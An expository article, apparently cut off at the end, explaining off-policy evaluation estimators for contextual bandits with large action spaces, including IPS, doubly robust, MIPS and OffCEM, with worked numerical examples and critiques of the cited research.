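# Yuta Saito and Thorsten Joachims on off-policy evaluation with large action spaces

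## Estimating how a new policy would do from old logs

Off-policy evaluation is the problem of estimating how well a new decision rule would perform, using only records from an older rule. It comes up in recommender systems, search engines, online advertising and other software that repeatedly makes the same kind of choice and stores the outcome. The usual methods work well when the rule chooses among a handful of options. Yuta Saito, who began a doctorate in computer science at Cornell University in 2021, and Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist at Cornell, studied the case of thousands of options, where those methods break down. Saito wrote in *第9回留学報告書* (2025), a report to the Japanese foundation that supported his studies, that off-policy evaluation and the related task of learning from logs had been his main subject since he arrived at Cornell. A November 2026 paper, *Efficient Offline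 Learning of Ranking Policies via Top-k Policy Decomposition* by Kishimoto, Narita and colleagues, lists his affiliation as Hanjuku-kaso, a company in Tokyo.

### Contexts, actions, rewards and policies

*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses the example of a streaming service's home page. Each time a user opens the page, the service fills one prominent slot with a playlist, a podcast or an audiobook. The context, $x$, is what the service knows about the user and the moment. The action, $a$, is the item it puts in the slot. The reward, $r$, is the feedback, which is 1 if the user plays the item and 0 otherwise. A policy, $\pi(a|x)$, gives the probability of each action in each context. Researchers call this setting a contextual bandit, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who learns only about the arm he pulls.

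A policy's value is the average reward it would earn:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[q(x,a)\big],$$

where $q(x,a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$ in context $x$. For the home page, the value is the share of visits on which the user plays the recommended item.

The service has been running one policy, the logging policy $\pi_0$, and has stored $n$ records of the form $(x_i, a_i, r_i)$. The goal is to estimate the value of a different policy, the target policy $\pi$, from these records. This is difficult because each record contains the reward for only one action. If the service showed a user a jazz playlist, the log doesn't show how that user would have responded to a podcast. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that medicine has the same problem, because a doctor sees how a patient fares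 only under the treatment given.

An A/B test measures the target policy by deploying it to some of the users, which exposes them to a bad policy if it turns out to be one. Kiyohara (2025), in the guest lecture *Off-policy evaluation and learning*, gives this as the reason to look for an estimate first, and Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, add that live tests do not scale to a long list of candidate policies. Estimating from logs does not affect users' experience, and a firm can do it for every candidate before choosing which to test live.

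### Three estimators

Any such estimate is random, because a different month's logs would have given a different number. Its bias is the difference between its average over many possible logs and the true value. Its variance measures how much it changes from one log to the next. The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance. An estimator that is right on average can therefore still do badly, because any single estimate may be far from the true value.

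Averaging the logged rewards estimates the value of the logging policy, so it can't be used to evaluate a different one. Kiyohara's lecture has an example with two actions, one worth +5 and the other −5. Suppose the logging policy picks the good action on 20% of visits. The logged rewards average −3, but a target policy that picks the good action on 80% of visits would average +3.

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) repairs the proportions. It multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight, the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by the logging policy's:

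$$\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i,a_i)\, r_i, \qquad w(x,a) = \frac{\pi(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}.$$

In the two-action example, the weights are 4 for the good action and 0.25 for the bad one, and the weighted average is $0.2 \times 4 \times 5 - 0.8 \times 0.25 \times 5 = 3$, the correct value. IPS makes no assumption about how rewards depend on contexts or actions, but it requires the right probabilities in the denominator. A firm that wrote its own logging policy often has those probabilities, or something close. The method is old but still in everyday use, and Huh and Seo (2026) call it a standard approach in *Variational Approach to Optimal IPS Estimator for Multi-logger Off-Policy Evaluation*.

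The direct method does without weights. An analyst fits a model $\hat q(x,a)$ that predicts the reward of any action in any context, and then averages its predictions over the actions the target policy would take:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{a} \pi(a|x_i)\, \hat q(x_i,a).$$

This has low variance and is right if the model is right. But Dudík and colleagues note that the analyst usually fits the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be accurate mainly in regions of the data that the target policy seldom visits. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, add that a misspecified model is hard to detect from the logs.

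The doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the model's predictions and uses importance weighting only to correct their errors on the logged actions:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_{a}\pi(a|x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w(x_i,a_i)\big(r_i-\hat q(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big].$$

The estimator is unbiased if either the probabilities in the weights or the model is correct, which is why it is called doubly robust. If the probabilities are correct, the correction cancels the model's errors on average, and if the model is correct, the correction averages zero whatever the weights are. Setting $\hat q$ to zero everywhere gives IPS.

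### Actions the old policy never tried

IPS is unbiased under common support, which means that the logging policy must give some probability to every action the target policy might take in a given context: $\pi(a|x) > 0$ implies $\pi_0(a|x) > 0$. If the logging policy never takes an action, the logs contain no records of that action to reweight.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out the size of the resulting error. It equals the expected reward that the target policy would collect from the unsupported actions, with a minus sign:

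$$\mathrm{Bias}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_{a:\,\pi_0(a|x)=0} \pi(a|x)\,q(x,a)\Big].$$

In effect, IPS treats every untried action as worth zero. Suppose a new policy devotes 30% of its recommendations to podcasts that the old one never showed, and users would play those podcasts 20% of the time. IPS will then underestimate the new policy's play rate by 0.06 on average, no matter how long the log is. When rewards are negative, IPS overestimates the new policy's value instead. Sachdeva and colleagues give a case with rewards between −1 and 0, a good policy worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy puts 60% of its choices on untried actions, each with a reward of −1, IPS scores it at −0.1 as well, and a learning algorithm may pick the bad policy even with unlimited data.

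For actions the old policy never tried, the doubly robust estimator relies on the model's predictions, so its estimates for those actions are only as good as the model. Common support is the assumption that the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take. Sachdeva and colleagues consider this unreasonable for many real systems, since a recommender with a large film or music catalogue may only ever show a small part of it.

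A firm can restore support by giving every item some small probability. That brings on the variance problem.

### Why many actions hurt

Suppose the logging policy picks items uniformly at random, the target policy always picks one particular item, and the log has 10,000 records. Users click 10% of the time whatever the item, so the target policy's true value is 0.1. The standard error of the estimate, which is the square root of its variance, depends heavily on the size of the catalogue.

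| | 10 actions | 1,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| Records showing the target's item, on average | 1,000 | 10 |
| Clicks among those records, on average | 100 | 1 |
| Importance weight of each such record | 10 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of IPS | about 0.01 | about 0.1 |

With 10 actions, the estimate will typically be between 0.09 and 0.11, which is accurate enough to compare policies. With 1,000 actions, the standard error is as large as the true value, 0.1. Each click on the target's item adds 0.1 to the estimate, so it can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. About 37% of such logs contain no click on the item and give an estimate of zero, and about 26% give at least twice the true value. The estimator is unbiased, so its average over many logs is still 0.1, but the firm has only one log. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 again would take a million records.

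One might hope that the doubly robust estimator would rescue the situation, and the variance formula for IPS shows why it mostly does not. Writing $\sigma^2(x,a)$ for the variance of the reward once context and action are fixed,

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}) = \mathbb{E}\big[w^2\sigma^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\pi_0}(w\,q)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_x\big(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_0}[w\,q]\big).$$

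The term $\mathbb{E}[w^2\sigma^2]$ is noise in the rewards, magnified by the weights. The middle term comes from the spread of the weights themselves, and the last one from differences between contexts. In the example with 1,000 actions they come to 90, 9.99 and 0. A reward model can remove only the 9.99. Even a doubly robust estimator with a perfect model of the click rate would have a standard error of about 0.095, against 0.1 for IPS. (With a perfect model one would of course use the direct method and have no error at all, but then one would hardly need the weights.)

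Saito and Joachims found the same pattern in simulation. When they held the log at 10,000 records and raised the number of actions from 10 to 5,000, both the variance and the mean squared error of IPS grew by a factor of more than 300. That is not far from proportional to the 500-fold increase in actions, roughly as expected from the arithmetic above. Their setting was demanding because the logging policy was slightly worse than random choice and the target policy took the best action at least 95% of the time, so the two had little in common. When they made the target policy uniformly random instead, with 1,000 actions, every estimator was accurate. A large number of actions leads to large errors when the new policy concentrates on actions that the old one rarely took, and firms hope an improved policy will do this.

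In the same simulations, with 1,000 actions, the mean squared error of IPS fell as Saito and Joachims made more of those actions unavailable to the logging policy. This missing support increased the bias, but the variance shrank faster. An estimator can therefore have a low mean squared error and still be badly biased.

One way to avoid this problem is to choose a better logging policy, if the firm can plan ahead. In a simulation with 10,000 items and a target policy that spreads its choices over the ten best, Douglas and colleagues compared uniform logging with logging restricted to the ten items that a rough reward estimate ranked highest. A thousand records from restricted logging gave an estimate as accurate as 100,000 from uniform logging. But the firm has to know roughly which items the target policy will choose. For a firm that knows neither the target policy nor the rewards in advance,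 Douglas and colleagues prove that uniform logging is the best protection against the worst case, which brings back the problem shown in the table above.

The problem is far worse for rankings, because each action is a whole ordered list. A catalogue of 100 items allows about $6 \times 10^{19}$ ordered lists of ten. Kishimoto and colleagues report that IPS and the doubly robust estimator both have extreme variance in this setting. The problem also persists for single items. Aouali (2026), in the doctoral thesis *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, describes reward models that extrapolate badly to rarely logged actions and importance weights that vary too much to be useful.

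### A limit on what any estimator can do

It is natural to suspect that IPS is just a crude method and that a cleverer formula would do better on the same data. Wang and colleagues showed that, without further assumptions, it would not do much better. They fixed the distribution of contexts and both policies, and let the rewards follow any pattern at all, so long as the expected reward stays between 0 and a ceiling $R_{\max}$ and the noise variance below a bound $\sigma^2$. They then asked for the smallest mean squared error that any estimator can guarantee across all those patterns. If contexts vary continuously, so that no context ever repeats, and the log is large enough, the answer is at least

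$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w^2\sigma^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[w^2R_{\max}^2\big]}{700\,n}.$$

IPS achieves this up to a constant factor, and so does the doubly robust estimator if its predictions stay within the same range. Because of the factor of 700, another estimator could still improve on them by a large constant, but its guaranteed error would still depend on the squared weights. When the logging policy is uniform over $K$ actions and the target policy always picks one, the average of $w^2$ is $K$, so the guaranteed error of every estimator grows in proportion to the number of actions.

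The proof relies on a deliberately difficult case, in which each pair of context and action has an expected reward of either zero or the maximum, assigned at random, so that seeing one pair is little help in predicting the next. The result does not apply, and IPS is no longer optimal, where contexts repeat often or where a reward model converges on the truth as data accumulate. An estimator that is optimal in the worst case also may not be the best on a given dataset. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the doubly robust estimator easily beat IPS, and the direct method sometimes beat both by a wide margin. They proposed their own estimator, SWITCH, which uses importance weights where these are small and the reward model where they are large. It did very well on their data, but when Saito and Joachims tried its doubly robust version with large action sets, it behaved much like the direct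 method, with low variance and high bias.

Real catalogues have more structure than this worst case. Someone who plays one jazz playlist is more likely to play another, so a record of the first is some evidence about the second. IPS ignores this evidence because it treats two nearly identical playlists as unrelated actions with separate weights. Saito and Joachims took the worst-case result as a reason to add such structure to the estimate through action embeddings, which describe each action by features such as a film's genre or a product's category.

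## The MIPS estimator: weighting action features instead of actions

A streaming service that logs which playlist it showed can also look up the playlist's genre. IPS weights each record by how much more or less likely the target policy is than the logging policy to show that playlist. Saito and Joachims proposed using the same comparison for the playlist's genre or other known features instead. They called the estimator marginalized inverse propensity scoring (MIPS) because it marginalizes, or sums, over all the actions that could have produced the same features.

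### The estimator and its two conditions

Let $e$ stand for the action embedding, so that each record becomes $(x_i, a_i, e_i, r_i)$. In the simplest case the action alone determines $e$, as a product determines its category. Saito and Joachims also allow embeddings that vary, such as a price that an algorithm sets afresh for each user, so in general an action produces $e$ with some probability $p(e|x,a)$. A policy's probability of producing $e$ is a sum over actions, and the marginal importance weight is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities:

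$$p(e|x,\pi) = \sum_a \pi(a|x)\,p(e|x,a), \qquad w(x,e) = \frac{p(e|x,\pi)}{p(e|x,\pi_0)}.$$

MIPS is IPS with this weight in place of the old one:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{MIPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(x_i,e_i)\, r_i.$$

In the earlier example, the logging policy is uniform and the target policy always picks the same one of 1,000 items. If the items fall into ten genres of 100 each, the logging policy showed that item's genre on a tenth of visits. About 1,000 of the 10,000 records now count, each with a weight of 10, and the standard error drops from about 0.1 to about 0.01, as it would if the catalogue had only ten items.

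That works because users in the example click on every item equally often. In general MIPS needs two conditions to be unbiased. Common embedding support means that the logging policy must be able to produce every embedding the target policy might produce. This is weaker than common support for actions, since some other action may have the same features as one the old policy never took. No direct effect means that the action influences the reward only through the embedding. Once the context and the embedding are fixed, the expected reward is the same whichever action produced them, and one can write it as $q(x,e)$. Then

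$$\mathbb{E}\big[w(x,e)\,r\big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_e p(e|x,\pi_0)\,\frac{p(e|x,\pi)}{p(e|x,\pi_0)}\,q(x,e)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_e p(e|x,\pi)\,q(x,e)\Big] = V(\pi).$$

The first step uses the no-direct-effect assumption to replace the reward with $q(x,e)$. The logging policy's probabilities then cancel, which requires common embedding support. This leaves the average reward when embeddings occur at the target policy's rates, which equals the target policy's value by the same no-direct-effect assumption.

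Lee, Arbour and Theocharous (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Embedded Spaces*, arrived at the same estimator independently and at about the same time.

### An action that the old policy never took

Saito and Joachims illustrate the weights with one context, three actions and three embeddings. The logging policy takes the actions with probabilities 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the target policy takes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.8 and 0. Their example has no rewards, so suppose the embeddings have mean rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5.

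| | Embedding 1 | Embedding 2 | Embedding 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under action 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Probability under action 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability under action 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Probability under the logging policy | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Probability under the target policy | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Marginal importance weight | 1.5 | 0.56 | 1.2 |
| Mean reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

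The target policy's true value is $0.45 \times 1 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$. MIPS averages $0.30 \times 1.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1.2 \times 0.5$, which is also 0.60. IPS can use only the records of action 2, which has a weight of 4 and a mean reward of 0.625, so it averages $0.2 \times 4 \times 0.625 = 0.50$. The missing 0.10 is the contribution to the target policy's value from action 1, which is absent from the log. MIPS recovers it because actions 2 and 3 produced the same three embeddings.

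The largest weight also falls, from 4 to 1.5. If the rewards are clicks, the variance each record contributes drops from 1.75 to about 0.50.

### What the features leave out

Features rarely capture everything that matters about an item. Saito and Joachims worked out the bias of MIPS when no direct effect fails but common embedding support holds:

$$\mathrm{Bias} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,e\sim\pi_0}\Big[\sum_{a<b}\pi_0(a|x,e)\,\pi_0(b|x,e)\,\big(q(x,a,e)-q(x,b,e)\big)\big(w(x,b)-w(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

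The sum runs over pairs of actions that could have produced the same embedding, and $\pi_0(a|x,e)$ is the probability that action $a$ produced it. Each pair contributes the product of its two probabilities, the difference in rewards, and the difference in weights. The product of the probabilities is close to zero if the embedding nearly identifies the action. The difference in rewards is small if the two actions are about equally good. The difference in weights is small if the target policy takes the two actions in nearly the same proportions as the logging policy, and it is zero if the policies are identical.

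Suppose two playlists share one embedding. The logging policy shows each half the time, and their rewards are fixed at 1 and 0.5. The target policy shows the better one with probability 1/3 and the worse one with probability 2/3, so its true value is 0.667. Both policies always produce the same embedding, so every marginal weight is 1 and MIPS averages the logged rewards to get 0.75, which is 0.083 too high. The theorem gives the same error: $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (1-0.5) \times (4/3-2/3) = 0.083$.

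With the target policy's preference reversed, its true value is 0.833, but MIPS still gives 0.75. If a firm's new policy picked better items within each genre but kept the same mix of genres, MIPS would estimate no improvement. *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (2025) raises the corresponding objection for training a policy, which is that MIPS can identify the best cluster of actions but not which action in it to take.

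The variance theorem shows what the firm gets in return. The marginal weight is an average of the ordinary weights over the actions that could have produced the embedding, $w(x,e) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0(a|x,e)}[w(x,a)]$, and averaging removes some of their spread. Under common support and no direct effect,

$$n\big(\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}}) - \mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{MIPS}})\big) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,e\sim\pi_0}\Big[\mathbb{E}[r^2|x,e]\;\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_0(a|x,e)}\big(w(x,a)\big)\Big].$$

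The right-hand side is never negative. It is large when rewards are noisy and when actions with very different weights share an embedding, and it is zero when the embedding identifies the action.

Saito and Joachims also remark that the variance of MIPS is never higher than that of IPS, even when the no-direct-effect assumption fails, and refer to their appendix for the proof. But that proof relies on the assumption, and the two playlists are a counterexample to the remark. With the original target policy, IPS multiplies the reward of 1 by 2/3 and the reward of 0.5 by 4/3. Every record therefore contributes 2/3, and the variance is zero. Under MIPS the records contribute 1 or 0.5, so the variance is $0.0625/n$. The theorem itself is unaffected, and Chandak, Liu and Lee (2025) list no direct effect among its conditions when they restate it in *Context-Action Embedding Learning for Off-Policy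 Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*. The example is contrived, since the weights happen to offset the rewards. With the reversed target policy, the variance of IPS is $0.25/n$, four times that of MIPS.

The two theorems imply a tradeoff between bias and variance. A detailed embedding reduces bias because it nearly identifies the action, but for the same reason it leaves the weights almost as spread out as those of IPS. A coarse embedding reduces variance but increases bias. The best tradeoff depends on the number of logged records, because variance shrinks as records accumulate and bias does not. For the reversed target policy, MIPS has the lower mean squared error up to 26 records, the two estimators tie at 27, and IPS is better beyond that. With thousands of actions, the variance of IPS is so much larger that IPS can need far more records than the firm has to outperform MIPS.

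### The 2022 experiments

Saito and Joachims first tested MIPS on synthetic data in which the rewards depended only on the context and the embedding, so the no-direct-effect assumption held by construction. With 10,000 records, the mean squared error of IPS was 1.38 times that of MIPS at 10 actions and 12.38 times at 5,000. With 1,000 actions, the ratio was 9.10 at 800 records and 4.87 at 25,600. Noisier rewards widened the gap, as the variance theorem predicts. The direct method had a lower error than MIPS only on the smallest log.

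They then deliberately broke the assumption by hiding some of the embedding's 20 binary dimensions from the estimator, even though all 20 affected the reward. The estimator's error fell at first and was lowest with 4 dimensions hidden, or with 8 hidden when it used exact marginal weights instead of estimated ones. Up to those points, hiding more dimensions increased the bias, but the drop in variance outweighed it.

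Finding the best number of dimensions to drop would require knowing the true value, so Saito and Joachims adapted an existing selection method called SLOPE. It computes an estimate and a confidence interval for each candidate set of dimensions and orders the candidates from the widest interval to the narrowest. It then picks the narrowest one whose estimate agrees with those of all the wider ones, allowing for the widths of the intervals. A larger disagreement is probably due to bias. The method assumes that bias grows as the intervals narrow, but it does not need to estimate the bias, which would be as hard as the original problem. Twenty dimensions have about a million subsets, so in practice the search is greedy. In the simulations, the selection helped most on small logs.

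The real-world test used logs from a Japanese fashion store that had run two policies in an A/B test. One chose items uniformly at random, and the other used Thompson sampling, a rule that shows an item about as often as it seems likely to be the best. Saito and Joachims estimated the Thompson sampling policy's click rate from the uniform policy's logs and compared the estimate with the actual click rate. The data had 240 actions (80 items in three positions on the page) and four embedding dimensions. Over 150 resamples of 100,000 records, MIPS with SLOPE was more accurate than IPS in about 80% of runs. Without SLOPE, MIPS did about as well as IPS.

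This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because the resamples all come from one store's log and 240 actions is a small catalogue for this problem. It also suggests that using all the given features was not enough on these data and that the gain came from discarding some of them.

### Estimating the weights

In the simulations, MIPS with exact marginal weights did better than MIPS with estimated ones when there were many actions, mostly because it had less bias. When Saito and Joachims increased the number of actions that the logging policy could not choose, MIPS with exact weights was unaffected and the gap widened.

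The reason is how they estimated the weights. They trained a classifier to predict the action from the context and the embedding, then averaged the ordinary weights $w(x,a)$ over its predictions. But an action the logging policy never took has no ordinary weight and never appears in the classifier's training data. In the three-action example, even a perfect classifier would give weights of 1.33, 0.44 and 0.80 instead of 1.5, 0.56 and 1.2. The average MIPS estimate would then fall to 0.50, the same value IPS gave, so MIPS loses its advantage on untried actions when the weights are estimated this way.

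A firm that knows $p(e|x,a)$, as it does for product categories, can avoid this by adding up the probabilities directly. Otherwise it can train a classifier, as Lee and colleagues did, to distinguish embeddings in the log from those the target policy would produce. If the classifier gives a probability $\eta$ that an embedding came from the target policy, the weight is $\eta/(1-\eta)$, which can be calculated without the ordinary weights.

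### The objection to no direct effect

Saito and Joachims concede that the assumption of no direct effect is hard to verify from logged data. A firm can compare the click rates of two popular playlists with the same features, and a clear difference would refute the assumption. But rarely shown playlists, the ones for which the firm needs the embedding, have too few records to compare. Shimizu and Forastiere (2023), in *Doubly Robust Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation with Large Action Spaces*, call the assumption unrealistic.

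In their conference slides, Saito and Joachims stress that MIPS may have its lowest error when the assumption that actions affect rewards only through their features is false, as in the experiment with hidden dimensions. This is true of mean squared error, but a firm still cannot infer from this how large the bias is in its own case.

Another reply is to learn the embedding from the log. *Learning Action Embeddings for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Golebiowski and colleagues, 2023) fits a reward model that gives each action a vector, then discards the model's predictions and uses the vectors as embeddings in MIPS. The vectors can be useful even when the predictions are poor. In a simulation with 1,000 records and 1,000 actions, the direct method had a mean squared error of 62.3, IPS 0.70 and MIPS with learned vectors 0.55. On samples of 10,000 records from the fashion store, their method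 beat IPS in about 75% of runs, against about 65% for MIPS with SLOPE. Learned embeddings did worse than the given features when those were complete, but better when enough of them were missing. Cief and colleagues acknowledge that a firm often doesn't know which case it is in.

Chandak and colleagues object that one vector per action is too rigid, because the same dose of adrenaline can save one patient and kill another. Their embeddings therefore depend on the context as well as the action. They train them to minimize reward prediction error together with upper bounds on the bias and variance of MIPS. Training has to balance the two bounds, since embeddings that identify the action more precisely lower the bias bound but raise the variance bound. Their method beat IPS in more than 75% of 30 runs on the fashion logs. However, it still needs the assumption of no direct effect, because the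 variance bound relies on it. The bias bound also compares every pair of actions, or about 50 million pairs for a catalogue of 10,000 items.

Taufiq, Cornish and colleagues (2023), in *Marginal Density Ratio for Off-Policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, do without embeddings altogether. They weight each record by the ratio of the two policies' probabilities of producing its reward:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{MR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_\pi(r_i)}{p_{\pi_0}(r_i)}\,r_i.$$

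This estimator requires common support for actions, but not the assumption of no direct effect. They prove that its variance is at most that of MIPS, which is at most that of IPS, if the firm knows all the weights exactly and no direct effect holds, so that MIPS is unbiased too. In simulations with 100 actions, which they adapted from those of Saito and Joachims, the estimator had the lowest error of the methods compared.

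A firm with click data can't expect the full benefit described in the theorem, because it has to estimate the weights. If the reward is a click, the weight of a clicked record is the target policy's click rate divided by the logging policy's, so a firm that knew this weight would already know the click rate it is trying to estimate. Taufiq and colleagues estimate the weights by regressing the ordinary importance weights on the reward, using separate training data. For clicks, this amounts to averaging the ordinary weights over the clicked records. If the firm does this on the same log it uses for evaluation, the resulting estimate is identical to that of IPS.

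Shimizu and Forastiere keep the embedding and add a reward model, in the manner of the doubly robust estimator:

$$\hat V_{\mathrm{MDR}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat q(x_i,a) + w(x_i,e_i)\big(r_i - \hat q(x_i,a_i,e_i)\big)\Big].$$

They state that it is unbiased if either the two conditions of MIPS hold or the reward model is perfect. In simulations it had lower bias and variance than MIPS, though they did not try it on real logs. The two MIPS conditions are not sufficient without a further condition, because their proof replaces $\hat q(x,a,e)$ with a prediction that ignores the action. Suppose the two playlists both have a reward of 0.75, so the no-direct-effect condition holds, but the model predicts 1 and 0.5. For the original target policy, the predictions average 0.667 and the correction averages zero, so the estimate is 0.667. The true value is 0.75, which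 plain MIPS would have estimated correctly.

Their own bias formula explains the result. It is the MIPS bias formula with the model's errors in place of the rewards, so a pair of actions adds no bias if the model is wrong by the same amount on both. The model can get the overall level wrong as long as it gets the differences between actions with the same embedding right. Saito and Joachims built their own answer to the objection, the OffCEM estimator, on a condition of this kind.

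## Clusters of actions: the OffCEM estimator and the POTEC learning method

MIPS shows no gain when a new policy picks better playlists within each genre but keeps the same mix of genres. A reward model can be used to compare playlists within a genre, and it doesn't have to be very good. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Conjunct Effect Modeling* (Saito, Ren and Joachims, 2023) proposed OffCEM, an estimator that weights clusters of actions and uses a reward model to estimate the differences within each cluster. Saito and Joachims later used the same idea to train policies, in a method called POTEC.

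### Splitting the reward

The analyst first sorts the actions into clusters, for instance by genre. Writing $c_a$ for the cluster of action $a$, the expected reward splits into two parts:

$$q(x,a) = g(x,c_a) + h(x,a).$$

The cluster effect $g$ is how much this user likes jazz playlists in general, say, and the residual effect $h$ is how much better or worse one particular jazz playlist is. If the cluster serves as the embedding, the assumption of no direct effect amounts to $h = 0$. OffCEM allows any $h$. It uses importance weights for the clusters and a reward model $\hat f$ for the rest:

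$$\hat V_{\mathrm{OffCEM}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a|x_i)\,\hat f(x_i,a) + w(x_i,c_{a_i})\big(r_i - \hat f(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big], \qquad w(x,c) = \frac{\pi(c|x)}{\pi_0(c|x)}.$$

Here $\pi(c|x)$ is the policy's total probability of choosing an action in cluster $c$. The formula is the doubly robust estimator with cluster weights in place of the ordinary ones, and it matches Shimizu and Forastiere's estimator if the embedding is the cluster. Saito and colleagues added an account of what the model has to get right and a way to fit it accordingly.

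### Local correctness

OffCEM is unbiased if the logging policy can reach every cluster the target policy might use and the model satisfies local correctness:

$$\hat f(x,a) - \hat f(x,b) = q(x,a) - q(x,b) \quad \text{for all } a, b \text{ in the same cluster.}$$

The model's error must be the same for every action in a cluster, but it can differ across clusters and contexts.

Take the two playlists from the MIPS example, with rewards of 1 and 0.5, which the target policy shows with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. Suppose a model predicts 0.8 and 0.3. The direct method averages the predictions and gets 0.467, well below the true value of 0.667. OffCEM starts from the same 0.467. Both playlists are in one cluster, so the cluster weight is 1, and every logged reward exceeds its prediction by 0.2. Adding that 0.2 gives 0.667. Other models do less well:

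| Predictions for the two playlists | Direct method | OffCEM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.3 (difference right) | 0.467 | 0.667 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 (difference too small) | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| 0 and 0 (same as MIPS) | 0 | 0.750 |
| 0.5 and 1 (difference reversed) | 0.833 | 0.833 |

The bias formula is the same as for Shimizu and Forastiere's estimator, so for a single pair of actions, the model reduces the bias if its predicted difference is closer than zero to the true difference. In the last row, the model reverses the order of the two playlists, and the error is twice that of MIPS.

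The assumption of no direct effect is about users, so if it is false, the analyst can only look for better features. Local correctness is a more useful condition because it concerns a model, which the analyst can improve. But no fitted model will satisfy it exactly, and it is hard to check for rare actions because the log has few records of them. If the old policy never showed a particular jazz playlist, the model has to predict how its reward differs from that of the other jazz playlists without any data on it.

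The variance depends only on the cluster weights. In the earlier example with 1,000 items and a 10% click rate, the reward-noise term was 90. Grouping the items into 50 equal clusters reduces it to 4.5.

### Learning differences from pairs

An ordinary regression tries to predict the level of each reward. Since only the differences within clusters affect the bias, Saito and colleagues fit those first. They collect pairs of records that share a context and a cluster but have different actions, and fit a function $\hat h$ to the gap between the two rewards, for example by least squares:

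$$\min_{\hat h}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\Big[(r_a - r_b) - \big(\hat h(x,a)-\hat h(x,b)\big)\Big]^2.$$

They then fit a baseline $\hat g(x,c)$ for each cluster to the part of the reward that $\hat h$ leaves unexplained, and use $\hat f = \hat g + \hat h$. The baseline is the same for every action in a cluster, so it cancels out of the differences between them and doesn't affect the bias. They add it to bring the predictions closer to the rewards, which lowers the variance.

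The pairs can be hard to find because the same user, or at least the same context, has to appear in the log twice with two different items from one cluster. Where such pairs are scarce, Saito and colleagues suggest pairing items from different clusters or using ordinary regression instead.

### How OffCEM performed

Their main experiment simulated a recommender with 200 users who kept coming back, so that pairs were available. By default it had 3,000 records, 1,000 actions and 50 clusters. The logging policy slightly favoured poor actions, and the target policy chose the best action about 80% of the time. The table gives OffCEM's mean squared error over 300 simulations as a fraction of each competing estimator's.

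| | IPS | MIPS | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 actions | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 actions | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4,000 actions | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 actions, 900 of them never logged | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.31 |

At 4,000 actions, OffCEM's error was about 92% lower than IPS's. Saito and colleagues write 99.1% in their text, which doesn't match their table. The advantage over IPS narrows in the last row partly because missing actions reduce the variance of IPS, as they did in the 2022 simulations.

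The comparison is harsher on MIPS than it needs to be, because nearly every action had its own embedding, which made MIPS behave like IPS. Each action had ten features with five possible values each, allowing almost ten million combinations for only 1,000 actions. In a separate test, Saito and colleagues included a fairer comparison, MIPS with the clusters as its embedding, which often had a large bias. Adding an ordinary reward model to the cluster weights gave a much lower error, and pairwise regression lowered it further. All of these results come from a simulation whose rewards had a cluster effect built in.

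They also used two public collections of labelled documents, EUR-Lex 4K with 3,956 labels and Wiki10-31K with 30,938. Each document became a context and each label an action. A correct label received a reward about 70% of the time and a wrong one about 30%. They had no features for grouping the labels, so they assigned them to 100 clusters at random. OffCEM still had the lowest error on both collections, and even cluster weights without a model beat IPS, the doubly robust estimator and the direct method. Because random clusters contain no information about which labels are alike, the gain must have come mainly from smaller weights. The results therefore give little evidence of how much a meaningful clustering would add.

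### From judging a policy to training one

Off-policy learning looks for a good policy instead of estimating the value of a given one. One approach is to fit a reward model and choose the action with the highest prediction, which inherits the model's bias. The other is to write the policy as $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable parameters $\theta$ such as the weights of a neural network, and to improve it in small steps along the policy gradient:

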